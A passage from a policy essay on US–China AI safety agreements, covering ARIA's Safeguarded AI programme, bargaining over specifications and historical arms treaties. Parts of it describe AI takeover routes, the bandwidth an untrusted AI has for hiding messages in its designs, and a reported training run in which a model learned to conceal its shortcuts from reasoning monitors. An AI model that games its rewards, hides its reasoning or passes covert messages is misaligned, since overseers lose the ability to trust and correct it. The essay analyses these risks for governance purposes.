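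The incident channel is a step of this kind. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, quote Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University as saying that it requires no strategic trust, only an admission that both sides are vulnerable. Named contacts and agreed categories of incident could help each side find out early in a crisis whether the other intended what its systems did. But a channel works only if someone answers, and Lim and Kok recall that in 1999 US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

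Sceptics can point to what both governments have done since the 2024 pledge. On 27 February 2026, the Pentagon rejected Anthropic's ban on using the company's models for fully autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) takes this as a clear sign that the Pentagon is unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards. That may go too far, because the Pentagon could object to a supplier setting its rules without planning to build such weapons. But neither the United States nor China signed a non-binding declaration on military AI at an international conference this year, according to Hayadan's *Fear of aiding the enemy is hindering international agreements*, which blames fear of losing military advantage. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* accuses both powers of abandoning efforts to prevent the worst outcomes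 of AI warfare.

An unwritten pledge is particularly weak. If China used an autonomous swarm next year, Washington could not cite a written commitment that Beijing had broken, and Beijing could say that Bessent had misdescribed the talks. Sheehan's approach does not depend on such a commitment, though Sheehan concedes that it may not be enough as the technology develops. The approach supports sharing locks and test methods more than it supports relying on what leaders say they agreed in private.

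On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand*, from the Prime Minister's Office, sets out plans to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a written "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 includes the United States, China and Russia, so Britain would at least be putting the question to the governments whose consent matters most. But the compact would cover far more than weapons, and "human oversight" could end up as open to interpretation as "context-appropriate" control.

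Negotiators could start with a narrow clause on nuclear launch, since Washington and Beijing have already published nearly the same wording on it. To make the clause exact, they would have to decide who may sign an authorisation, how soon it expires and whether anyone may sign in advance. A rival would learn something about how a country plans to retaliate from the last two answers, though none of the three would reveal a launch code.

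## Britain's Safeguarded AI programme and bargaining over specifications

Diplomats usually settle details, such as how soon a launch authorisation expires, by trading concessions. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government agency, has paid researchers to look for more systematic methods, in which parties who disagree state their requirements and a procedure searches for a specification they can all accept. The work is part of ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme.

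### What ARIA funded and what has changed

David Dalrymple, lead author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, was the programme's first director. He planned to build a "gatekeeper", a system that would use a world model, a safety specification and proofs to keep other AI systems safe. The programme's Technical Area 1.4 deals with how to decide what the specification should contain. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), the call for proposals, offered £3.4 million to between two and six teams for up to 18 months. Among other things, it asked for ways to "navigate irreconcilable differences" in people's goals and tolerance for risk. Teams had to publish their work openly because ARIA hoped the programme's tools would become the platform for a "global assurance mechanism". Many parties could then use the tools to check whether AI systems complied with internationally agreed norms.

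ARIA chose six teams and lists their projects on its *Safeguarded AI* web page. Markus Brill leads a project that uses social choice theory, the mathematics of voting, to combine people's safety preferences. Aviv Ovadya leads one on public deliberation about specifications, and a group at Birmingham and the German CISPA centre works on verifying safety without exposing private data. The other three projects concern AI that follows the law, formal models of society, and the governance of AI research organisations.

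The rest of the programme has changed a great deal. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says he cancelled an £18 million competition to develop specialised AI for the gatekeeper because ordinary frontier models were improving so quickly that he expected them to gain many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, as updated in mid-2026, adds that the plan was based on the assumption, since proved false, that high-risk AI might not become openly available. A gatekeeper offers little protection if people can get equally powerful AI without it.

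Nora Ammann has since replaced Dalrymple as director. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's new thesis of May 2026, she writes that timely international consensus on gatekeepers "has become less likely". The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with verified software that can withstand cyberattacks. By December, the only call still open was for cybersecurity projects, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. The new thesis keeps the work on bargaining, but ARIA's staff, who were among the best placed to judge the chances of an international agreement, have lowered their expectations.

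### Combining requirements

The 2024 call suggests working with "reach-avoid" specifications, which state where a system must end up and what it must avoid on the way. *Policy Synthesis for Finite Populations of MDP Agents under Aggregate Reach-Avoid Chance* (2026) gives an exact version for a group of systems, such as a fleet of drones. Let T be the target region, U the unsafe region and k the deadline. The requirements are:

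*P(share of the fleet in T at time k ≥ α) ≥ 1 − δ₁*

*P(share of the fleet in U at time t ≤ β) ≥ 1 − δ₂, for every t ≤ k*

Here α is the share that must arrive, β is the largest share that may be in the unsafe region, and δ₁ and δ₂ are the chances of failure that the parties will tolerate. The safety requirement applies to each moment separately. Over a flight of 100 time steps with independent failures, a δ₂ of 1 percent gives a 63 percent chance of at least one violation (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Negotiators would need to say whether their limit covers each moment or the whole flight.

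Rival states should find it easier to agree on what an AI system must not do than on what it should achieve. Two states' prohibitions are easy to combine, because a system that stays out of both unsafe regions satisfies both. A system can satisfy any number of prohibitions by doing nothing, unless inaction is itself harmful, but it would then achieve neither state's goals. Goals are harder to combine, because the two target regions may not overlap, or one state's target may lie inside the region that the other forbids.

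If requirements conflict, someone has to relax at least one of them. *Feasibility Restoration under Conflicting STL Specifications with Pareto-Optimal Refinement* (2026) uses the example of a self-driving car with an out-of-control vehicle behind it. The car could escape into the emergency lane, but traffic rules forbid that. A controller that broke the rule as little as possible would accept a greater risk of collision. The paper's method instead looks for the Pareto frontier, the set of options that can't be improved in one respect without getting worse in another. It shows how much more rule-breaking each further reduction in risk would require, but people still have to choose among the options.

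The parties must also decide how much risk to accept. For this, the call suggests a curve that the nuclear and aviation industries use, which shows how often accidents kill at least a given number of people. If F(N) is the yearly frequency of accidents with N or more deaths, a simple limit has the form:

*F(N) ≤ C / Nᵃ*

Suppose two states both accept one fatal accident in 1,000 years, so C is 0.001. One sets a at 1, while the other, which is more afraid of large disasters, sets it at 2. For accidents that kill at least 1,000 people, the first accepts one in a million years and the second one in a billion. For a million deaths or more, their limits differ by a factor of a million. A system that stays below both curves would satisfy both states. But a proof of this would depend heavily on the world model, because nobody has records of AI disasters comparable to the long records of component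 failures that nuclear engineers can use.

### A bargaining example

Kolly and Segerie, in *Davidad’s Bold Plan for Alignment*, describe an early version of Dalrymple's plan in which developers would produce many candidate policies for an AI system and calculate how much each party would gain from each one. A "bargaining solver" would then choose among them. One well-known method comes from the mathematician John Nash, who proposed in 1950 that the parties choose the option with the largest product of gains:

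*(A's payoff − A's payoff with no deal) × (B's payoff − B's payoff with no deal)*

In this invented example, states A and B choose between a loose, a middle and a strict safety specification. B always gets 0 if there is no deal.

| Specification | Payoff to A | Payoff to B | Product if A gets 0 with no deal | Product if A gets 3 with no deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 6 | 2 | 12 | 6 |
| Middle | 4 | 4 | 16 | 4 |
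| Strict | 2 | 5 | 10 | None, because A refuses |

All three specifications are on the Pareto frontier, so Pareto efficiency alone isn't enough to choose between them. If both states get 0 without a deal, the middle specification has the largest Nash product.

Rivals can use the product without comparing one state's gains with the other's. If B doubled the scale on which it reports its payoffs, every product would double and the choice would stay the same. Adding the payoffs instead would make the result depend on B's choice of units. The loose and middle specifications would tie at 8 on the original scale, but the middle and strict ones would tie at 12 on the doubled scale.

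Now suppose that A pulls ahead in AI and would get 3 without a deal. The product is then highest for the loose specification, as it is whenever A's no-deal payoff is between 2 and 6. A's lead has weakened the agreed specification, even though neither state has changed its opinion of any of the specifications. B accepts the loose one because a payoff of 2 is still better than nothing.

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) describes something similar in practice. It argues that governments never established how much AI risk society would accept, and that arms-race reasoning replaced such a threshold and lowered standards. The example also shows why a state might race before it negotiates, since A's payoff from the deal rises from 4 to 6. A could get the same result by exaggerating its lead, if B believed it. But evidence that an unrestrained race would endanger the leader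 too would reduce A's no-deal payoff. If that payoff fell below 2, the middle specification would again have the highest product.

### Mixtures and vetoes

The two states could also mix specifications, for example by applying the loose one to some AI systems and the middle one to others. If payoffs are proportional to the shares and A's no-deal payoff is 3, the best mixture is three quarters loose and one quarter middle, which gives a product of 6.25, slightly higher than 6.

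*Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (Choo, Goldberg and Teh, 2026) studies how to find mixtures of options that every party accepts. Goldberg is a member of Brill's team. Each party has a minimum standard and answers only yes or no to each proposed mixture. In one example, three parties require scores of at least 0.6, 0.7 and 0.3, and none of the three available options meets all three standards. A mixture of 25, 60 and 15 percent gives them 0.64, 0.725 and 0.32, so all three accept. If no mixture works, the algorithm proves it, so the parties know they need new options rather than more talks about the old ones.

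The method assumes that each party judges a mixture by its average result. This is reasonable for routine failures, but a state that fears a single catastrophe would not be much reassured by a mixture that sends only 10 percent of requests to a dangerous model. The method also assumes that the parties answer honestly. A state could hold out for a better mixture by rejecting ones it would accept, and the algorithm might then wrongly report that no agreement was possible.

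Brill's team has also used its ARIA funding to study which options a society should allow at all. Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, give three reasons to rule an option out: too few people accept it, it comes at a disproportionate cost to a minority, or a clearly better option exists. Each voter ranks the options and marks the acceptable ones. Under the rule that Dong and colleagues favour, a united group of s voters out of n, up to half of them, can veto this share of the options:

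*s / (n − s)*

Out of 100 voters, a group of five can veto about 5 percent of the options, a group of 20 can veto a quarter, and a group of 50 can veto all of them. Voters cannot join in vetoing an option they have marked as acceptable.

Dong and colleagues tested the rule on several datasets, including 319 votes on AI answers to ethical questions. In 50 of those votes, simple majority approval let through an answer that a minority should have been able to block under a proportional veto. A rule that protected only minorities let through an answer with less than majority support in 52 votes. The combined rule avoided both failures but did not always satisfy the third principle, so Dong and colleagues added a step that compares the remaining options in pairs.

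The rule is much less useful when the voters are two rival states. Each could veto every option it found unacceptable, except possibly its own favourite, which is roughly what any two governments negotiating a treaty can already do. With ten states and one vote each, the United States and China could together veto only a quarter of the options, and neither would accept that. Dong and colleagues also assume that voters are truthful and interchangeable, as citizens in an election are supposed to be.

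The same ARIA project supported *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules* (2026), which treats two methods of training AI on human preferences as voting rules. The analysis could help a developer whose users disagree, but training a model on combined preferences doesn't prove that it will follow them.

### Proofs under both states' world models

Even if two states agree on a specification, they may disagree about the world in which the system must meet it. They could then require the developer to prove the guarantee twice, once under each state's world model.

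In the data centre from the discussion of self-copying, a gateway limits how fast a model's weights can leave. Suppose the weights take up a terabyte and the operators want at least 30 days to notice a leak. If State A believes that nobody can compress the weights to less than a quarter of their size, it can let the gateway send at most about 770,000 bits per second, enough to serve 400 users at 40 words per second each. State B thinks that compression to a tenth is possible, which lowers the limit to about 310,000 bits per second and 160 users. A proof that holds under both assumptions has to use B's lower limit.

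The more pessimistic state therefore sets the limit, and it could abuse this. If B insisted on a model in which the weights shrink to a thousandth of their size, the gateway could serve only one user, and B would in effect have vetoed the data centre without objecting to the specification. To prevent this, the parties would need a test for admitting a world model, such as whether its assumptions fit published experiments that both sides can repeat.

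They could instead average the two models' predictions, but they would have to agree on how much weight to give each model. Suppose A's model gives a failure probability of one in a million and B's gives one in 1,000. With equal weights, the average is about one in 2,000. If A's model gets 99 percent of the weight, the average falls to about one in 91,000. Using the worst case, one in 1,000, avoids the argument over weights.

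Dalrymple's early plan assumed the worst case for this kind of uncertainty, which nobody can reliably express as a probability. It used infra-Bayesianism, a mathematical framework that calculates worst-case results over a collection of world models. Kolly and Segerie report a claim that only three people fully understood it, which would be a serious obstacle for an international project. Ammann still wants the programme's tools to handle both ordinary probabilities and uncertainty that has none. But worst-case methods protect only against the possibilities in the collection. If both states have overlooked the same danger, the proof can hold under both models and still fail in reality.

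### Who may amend a specification

States would have to revise a specification as AI changed. In Kolly and Segerie's plan, software would track every edit to the specification and the world model, much as programmers track changes to code, and record which parties approved. New concepts in the world model might require the parties to rewrite older requirements. Because the software would only record approvals, the parties would have to set out in the treaty whose approval a change needs.

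Loosening a specification leaves existing proofs valid, because a system that met the stricter version also meets the looser one. Tightening it may require new proofs for every system in use. A treaty might let either state tighten the specification on its own for 30 days in an emergency, but require both to agree before loosening it. That would allow a quick response to a new danger, although a state that had fallen behind could misuse the power to delay its rival.

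Amendment rules also determine whether a growing lead weakens an existing agreement. In the invented example, suppose the states sign the middle specification when both would get 0 without a deal, and A's no-deal payoff later rises to 3. If any change requires both signatures, B can refuse to loosen the specification, and A has no reason to withdraw because the agreement still gives it 4. But if the agreement expires and the states bargain afresh, the loose specification has the highest Nash product. A fixed term therefore favours whichever state's position has improved relative to the other's. If A's no-deal payoff rose above 4, A would do better to leave the agreement under any amendment rules.

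New discoveries can undermine a proof even if nobody edits the specification. If researchers found a way to compress weights to a twentieth of their size, both states' models of the gateway would be wrong. The treaty would need to say who can declare an assumption out of date and whether systems must stop while engineers look for new proofs. If the declaration required both states' signatures, either state could refuse to sign and keep relying on an assumption that no longer held.

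### Research that rivals could share

Before rivals can bargain over specifications, they need tools that both of them trust. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, ask which research they could do together without harming their own security. They consider four risks:

- The research could make AI more capable everywhere, including in dangerous ways.
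- It could help the rival more than it helps one's own side.
- It could reveal secrets, such as weaknesses in a country's infrastructure.
- It could give the rival an opportunity to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

The paper then compares four areas of research. Verification mechanisms confirm claims about AI, such as how much compute a training run used. Protocols are agreed procedures and standards, such as a common definition of an AI incident. Infrastructure includes shared computers and software for safety research. Evaluations are tests of what models can do.

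Verification and protocols came out as the least risky areas for rivals to cooperate on. Verification mostly confirms what a developer has already claimed, so it is less likely to produce new capabilities, and protocols record what all the parties already know. Shared computers could also help a rival build more powerful systems. Joint evaluations could teach a rival how to get the best performance out of a model, and tests for weapons knowledge or hacking could expose secrets.

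Verification still has risks. Inspectors might learn about a data centre's security, and a state that helped design a verification system might hide a flaw that let it fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest paying people to find flaws and developing such systems in the open, which fits ARIA's requirement that teams publish their work. Protocols are more exposed to politics, because states and companies often try to shape international standards to suit themselves. Bargaining over a specification would have the same weakness, even if rivals had built the software for it together.

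Bucknall and colleagues based their ranking on their judgement of the risks, which they did not measure. They also did not compare the benefits of the four areas, so the safest area to share may not be the most useful. They describe formal verification as badly underdeveloped for language models and complex agents. American and Chinese researchers do cooperate, however. In 2017, China overtook Britain as the main source of foreign co-authors for American AI safety researchers, and it still held that position when Bucknall and colleagues wrote.

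One recent system shows how rivals might cooperate on verification without exposing their models. *Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) uses zero-knowledge proofs to show that small changes to a given input would not change a neural network's answer, without revealing the network's weights. ARIA did not fund this work, which addresses the same problem as the Birmingham project. The developer first publishes a cryptographic commitment to the weights, which ties the proof to one network. A rival would still need to confirm that this was the network in use. For a network with 2.9 million parameters, producing the proof took five minutes and checking it took ten seconds, but a language model with 100 billion parameters is more than 30,000 times larger.

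### Whether methods for stakeholders suit states

Dalrymple has proposed a "neorealist" test for any strategy on AI. The strategy should leave a coalition of the important decision-makers better off than they would otherwise be, and the coalition must be powerful enough to carry it out. Each member judges the result by the preferences it would actually have if it were well informed. The strategy doesn't have to satisfy everyone or be fair to those outside the coalition.

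In the invented example, when A's no-deal payoff is 3, the strict specification fails this test because A would get only 2. The loose and middle specifications pass. The test can therefore rule out proposals that a powerful state would reject, but the states still have to bargain over the rest. The condition that the states be well informed is also hard to meet. Two governments may disagree mainly about how likely AI is to escape human control, and a proposal that would benefit both can then look like a bad deal to one of them.

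ARIA's call instead aimed to have AI serve "humanity at large" through representative public input. Dalrymple's test gives weight to whoever can make or break an agreement, which might include a few large companies but not most of the world's population. Kolly and Segerie write that any such bargain would have to settle whether the parties are countries, religions, companies or future generations, who would represent them, and how much weight each would get. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls disagreement over how AI should behave "a fundamentally unsolvable problem", but notes that people often accept a vote as a fair way to manage it. States have not accepted an equivalent procedure for questions of national security.

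States also differ from the stakeholders of a hospital or a power company in ways that affect the mathematics of bargaining. They can strengthen their position by building data centres before negotiations, and they can use their intelligence services to disguise their preferences. They may also withdraw from an agreement that a court could enforce on a hospital. A government may not have one consistent set of payoffs. In 1974, for example, the American president, defence secretary and arms control agency all wanted different limits on nuclear tests.

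The methods could still help negotiators without making the decision for them. Each government could privately calculate which proposals would leave it better off and discard those that were worse for both sides. Each could then answer yes-or-no questions through a program that both had checked. The program could keep the answers secret and report either an acceptable mixture of the options or that none of them would work. Neither government would have to show the other its payoffs, though either could still give false answers.

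## Whether narrow specifications would leave the main risks unaddressed

Suppose that the United States and China signed a specification and exchanged valid proofs. They would have ruled out catastrophe only if every route to it breaks at least one of the properties they proved. Let K be the set of all sequences of events that end in catastrophe, and let Bᵢ be the set of sequences that break property i. For n properties, the condition is:

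*K ⊆ B₁ ∪ B₂ ∪ … ∪ Bₙ*

The symbol ∪ combines the sets, so the right-hand side contains every sequence that breaks at least one property. If any sequence in K breaks none of the properties, catastrophe remains possible even if every proof is correct.

Coverage is the share of the ways to catastrophe that a specification would rule out. These should be weighted by probability, since some are much likelier than others. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) gives an example from spaceflight. Engineers used formal verification to show that software bugs would not cause the Perseverance lander to fail when it reached Mars in 2021. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20 percent of the risk to software. Perfect software would therefore cut the chance of failure only from about 50 to 40 percent.

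### Five routes and four specifications

Dalrymple has listed several routes to a catastrophe from which life on Earth could never recover, all of which he finds plausible:

- Misuse: people use AI to destroy the world or take it over permanently.
- Power-seeking: an AI system does the same on its own account, by force.
- Economic squeeze: AI acquires nearly all the means of production through transactions that each look innocent.
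- Superpersuasion: an AI system produces material that reliably makes people adopt its goals.
- Security dilemma: AI favours attackers, and militaries strike first because their AI systems cannot make believable promises to each other.

The table compares these routes with the four candidate specifications. The entries are judgements, and they assume that both states keep the rules.

| Route | Ban on self-copying | Ceiling on training compute | Limits on weapons knowledge | Human control of military force |
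|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | No effect | Delays | Blocks in part | No effect |
| Power-seeking | Blocks in part | Delays | Blocks in part | Blocks in part |
| Economic squeeze | No effect | Delays | No effect | No effect |
| Superpersuasion | No effect | Delays | No effect | No effect |
| Security dilemma | No effect | Delays | No effect | Blocks in part |

Limits on AI systems' weapons knowledge would hinder a terrorist group but not a government with its own weapons laboratory, and they would not stop cyberattacks. The ban on self-copying would restrain a power-seeking system as long as its weights stayed on machines covered by the agreement. A gate on missile launches would stop such a system from firing a state's own missiles, but not from acquiring other weapons. The gate would also slow automated escalation between two armies, though a president could still order a launch out of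 fear.

The compute ceiling affects every route, because more capable AI makes them all easier. But it only delays them, since better training methods produce more capable models with the same compute and developers could keep using their existing models. Nothing else in the table hinders the economic squeeze or superpersuasion.

Dalrymple prefers to look for guarantees that hold in the worst case rather than list failures and block them one by one. He assumes that when several possible systems would do equally well in training, developers end up with the most dangerous one. One guarantee that could hold even then is a proof that the system will shut down within a fixed time. It would also cover unlisted routes, as long as they depend on the system continuing to run. It would help least against gradual routes, because a company or government that had come to depend on the system would start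 it again.

### Losing influence without breaking a rule

The economic pressure does not require an AI system that seeks power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of their societies through many small, reasonable decisions. Nora Ammann of the Safeguarded AI programme co-wrote the paper.

They argue that institutions serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, the need weakens. For example, a government that gets most of its revenue from taxing AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens. Competition discourages restraint, because a company that keeps its human managers may lose to one that replaces them with AI. The changes also reinforce one another, since whoever gains economic power can use it to influence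 politics and culture. Making each AI system obey its operator is not enough, because the operators are under the same pressure.

This could happen without any violation. Suppose that AI systems manage 5 percent of a country's capital, which grows by 12 percent a year, while the other 95 percent grows by 3 percent. The AI systems would manage half of the capital after about 35 years and 90 percent after about 61. During that time, every running copy could be on an authorised list, every model could lack information about weapons, and a human could approve every military strike.

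Negotiators could try to write a specification for this too, such as a cap on the share of capital that AI manages. But they would have to decide whether a human fund manager who always follows an AI system's advice still manages the fund. Each state would also have to check decisions in millions of the other's companies, and no gateway or launcher could enforce the cap. A treaty could at least let both states keep people in certain jobs without either falling behind the other, although third countries might overtake them both.

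The argument is a forecast, and it may underestimate people's ability to respond. In the example, voters and owners would have decades to tax AI-managed capital or take back control of it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a version presented at a machine-learning conference, stress that AI would weaken human influence over the state and culture as well as the economy. People might therefore lose the means to reverse the change before most of them wanted to. The severity of the risk depends largely on speed, and AI could change an economy much faster than these growth rates imply.

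### Fear of a rival's dominance

Governments may care less about accidents than about what a rival would do with AI that works perfectly. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) names three dangers of a race: a rival might win, the race might cause a war, and humanity might lose control of AI. Safety specifications mainly concern loss of control, so a proof that American AI reliably obeys American orders would not reassure a Chinese general who fears how the United States would use it.

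Some strategists think that superintelligent AI could find and destroy a rival's missile submarines or build a leak-proof missile defence. Others, such as the political scientist James Fearon, argue that countermeasures would defeat both. Rendall and colleagues point out that even unjustified fears of this kind could make states quick to shoot in a crisis. States are also likely to disagree about who is ahead, because AI is harder to count than planes or missiles.

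*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) asks how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. If it cannot, a rival might start a preventive war. A pledge is believable if the country making it would lose more than it gained by breaking it. If the United States would gain 10 by breaking its pledge and lose 50 in trade and reputation, a rival can expect it to keep its word. But if powerful AI later raised the gain to 1,000 and cut the loss to 20 by making the country less dependent on trade, the rival could no longer rely on the pledge. New leaders may also take over, or the current ones may change their intentions once they have the power.

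Spending money to show good faith does not solve this, because a state that planned to attack would pay just as willingly for protection until it was strong enough. Patell and Guest see more promise in putting assets in escrow, which the United States would get back only if it kept its pledge. But the assets would have to be worth more than dominance over a rival, and it is hard to imagine what they could be.

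They also consider "foreclosure guarantees", which would make aggression impossible rather than just deter it. For example, the United States could guarantee that its AI systems could not design decisive new weapons, or would refuse to even if their operators asked. One version would write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how models should behave. This would be a safety specification, but a much broader one than the four candidates. The United States and China would surely disagree about how "sovereignty" applies to Taiwan.

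The technical problems are at least as serious. Developers cannot yet make models refuse reliably, and a rival would also have to rule out secret systems. A model that knew nothing about weapons might still make scientific discoveries that others could turn into weapons. The guarantee would also have to pass from each generation of AI to the next. If G(n) means that generation n has the guarantee, the requirement is:

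*G(n) ⇒ generation n helps to build generation n + 1 only if G(n + 1)*

A system that met this requirement would refuse to help its developers remove the guarantee. Patell and Guest warn that this could make loss of control more likely, because being able to change an AI system's goals is often considered essential for preventing accidents.

Still, a rival may not need complete reassurance. Suppose China puts the chance that AI-enabled dominance is possible at 40 percent, the chance that the United States would achieve it at 50 percent, and the chance that it would then threaten China's survival at 50 percent. The product is a 10 percent chance of disaster. If diplomacy and other measures halved the chance of such a threat, the total would fall to 5 percent. That would be enough reassurance if China would risk war only when the total exceeded, say, 7 percent. A compute ceiling on both countries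 could reduce the chance that the United States would achieve dominance, so it is the only one of the four candidates that directly addresses that fear.

### Harm that nobody can specify

The technical objection is that harm in the open world is too complicated to specify or model. Dickson discusses a machine that comes with a proof that it will never make harmful DNA. To predict exactly what a new virus would do to a person, engineers would have to simulate years in the life of a human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of its kind covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell.

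Misinformation is even harder to model, because a chatbot's developer cannot know who will read an answer or where they will repost it. Even a real photograph can mislead people when presented out of context. Dickson concludes that no one will obtain strong guarantees against most of the AI threats that matter most. Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, says that the biological proposals would need about a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He supports using AI to write verified software but does not consider it a substitute for other work on AI safety.

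Ammann has replied that a world model need not be exact, only sound, meaning that it may overstate a danger but never understate it. To show that a virus cannot infect people, she suggests pairing each of its proteins with each protein on the surface of human cells and modelling whether the pair could let the virus in. If a virus had 30 proteins and human cells displayed 3,000, there would be 90,000 pairs, each involving only a tiny patch of cell membrane. Because it errs on the side of caution, the method would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies.

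This is a good answer to the claim that engineers would need to simulate a whole body, but the test does not cover all harmful DNA. A gene for a toxin could pass, because a toxin can kill without entering cells as a virus does. Ammann also accepts that current methods are not ready for this.

She also proposes a way to stop an untrusted AI system from hiding messages in its work. If 1,024 designs would all meet a specification, the system's choice of one could carry 10 bits of hidden information, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. If engineers prove that only one design meets the specification, the system can only provide that design or decline, which carries at most one bit. Few real problems have a single correct answer, but engineers could instead limit the number of acceptable ones.

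Ammann concedes much of Dickson's point about language. She does not think the approach can make chatbots safe, but considers it better suited to well-understood systems such as power grids and supply chains. She expects many narrow guarantees to add up, especially if they protect the infrastructure that an attacker or a rogue AI system would target. Critics complain that advocates of guaranteed safe AI use narrow, well-understood systems to argue that it is feasible, but general-purpose AI to argue that it matters. The complaint is fair, because securing a power grid would reduce the damage from several routes to catastrophe but would do almost nothing about superpersuasion.

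Dickson wrote before AI made proofs so much easier to produce, but he already expected AI to help prove theorems. His objection is mainly about world models and specifications, so easier proofs do not resolve it.

### Better scores, same conduct

Negotiators may be tempted to replace a harm they cannot specify with a sign of it that they can measure. A recent accident at Google illustrates the danger. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google penalized a model for taking shortcuts, meaning getting a high score without properly doing the task, and mistakenly applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning.

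*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes results from Google's safety report. During training with a penalty on its reasoning, the model's use of terms related to shortcuts fell by 61 percent, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26 percent. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. If the number of shortcuts rose in line with the signs, the number it did not mention roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4 ÷ 11.2 = 4.1). In a similar run without the penalty, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often throughout.

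This was a small run that did not contribute to any Google product, and one accident cannot show how often this happens. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. But Google's accident shows why a government would want to know how developers achieved such an improvement. If they trained the model against the same signs that the testers looked for, the model might only have become better at hiding its cheating.

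The problem affects some specifications more than others. A treaty that required a model's reasoning never to mention self-copying would give developers a reason to repeat Google's mistake deliberately, but a proof about the launcher holds whatever the model writes or conceals. Tests for weapons knowledge fall between these two, because a model may withhold knowledge during testing.

A satisfied measure can also make governments careless. Suppose that a specification has coverage c, and that the remaining risk grows by a fraction g because governments relax or developers move to activities the treaty does not cover. The total risk is then:

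*new risk = old risk × (1 − c) × (1 + g)*

Suppose an agreement removes a share c of the total risk, but complacency makes the remaining risk grow by a fraction g. The agreement reduces total risk only if g is less than c ÷ (1 − c). With coverage of 30 percent, the benefit disappears if the remaining risk grows by about 43 percent. With coverage of 20 percent, growth of 25 percent is enough, so even a little complacency can make a very narrow agreement harmful.

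### Two treaties that began narrow

States have often moved a restricted activity to where a treaty still allowed it, as the superpowers did when they took their nuclear tests underground. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a clear example. According to the reference publisher EBSCO, it limited the United States and Britain to 525,000 tons of capital ships each, Japan to 315,000 tons, and France and Italy to 175,000 tons each. No capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons. But the treaty did not limit the number of cruisers, destroyers or submarines, according to Naval History and Heritage Command's *Washington Naval Treaty*.

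The gap resulted from disagreement rather than oversight. According to Naval Gazing (2018), Britain wanted 70 cruisers to patrol its empire, far more than the United States or Japan would accept. The negotiators therefore dropped any limit on the number or total tonnage of smaller warships, which they defined as ships below 10,000 tons with guns of no more than 8 inches. Navies soon made these maximums the standard for new cruisers, according to StMU Research Scholars, a history site at St. Mary's University in Texas. The American Pensacola class, for example, came in just under 10,000 tons, carried ten 8-inch guns and could reach 32 knots, while no American battleship of the time could exceed 21 knots.

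A compute ceiling could have the same effect, with developers making many training runs just below the limit.

The naval powers did widen their agreement in London in 1930, when the United States, Britain and Japan extended the limits to cruisers, destroyers and submarines. France and Italy declined to sign. EBSCO's *London Naval Treaty* lists limits of 150,000 tons of destroyers each for the United States and Britain and 105,500 tons for Japan. No destroyer could exceed 1,850 tons, which stopped navies from building larger ships and calling them destroyers. Each of the three countries was allowed 52,700 tons of submarines.

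But Japan was no longer willing to accept a smaller navy than the United States or Britain. Its delegates walked out of the next conference on 15 January 1936, and the U.S. Naval Institute reports that American and British leaders were not alarmed because they were sure they would win any race. In 1938, according to the encyclopedia entry *Washington Naval Arms Limitation Treaty*, Japan would not confirm that its new battleships were within the size limits, and naval arms control collapsed. Loopholes alone cannot explain the collapse, since the 1930 treaty had closed most of the gaps in the earlier one. Japan had come to reject the unequal limits, and its rivals did not fear a race enough to offer it equality.

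The treaties on the ozone layer turned out very differently. On 22 March 1985, 28 countries signed the Vienna Convention, which set no binding targets for reducing ozone-destroying chemicals, as Kuthunur recounts for History.com. It focused on research, cooperation and monitoring, and IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* notes that many people were disappointed. About a month later, scientists published their discovery of the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. In September 1987, 46 countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which restricted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, and halons, used in fire extinguishers. Every UN member state has since joined.

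The discovery helped, and so did industry's development of replacements for CFCs. Dialogue Earth reports that DuPont, a chemical company with about a quarter of the CFC market in the late 1970s, identified a replacement in 1976 and patented a way to make it in 1980. American industry opposed a ban until 1986, when DuPont had alternatives ready, according to earth.fm's *Back from the brink*. GESDA's *We Solved the Ozone Hole Problem 40 Years Ago* quotes experts who say the small number of negotiators and the easing of the Cold War also helped.

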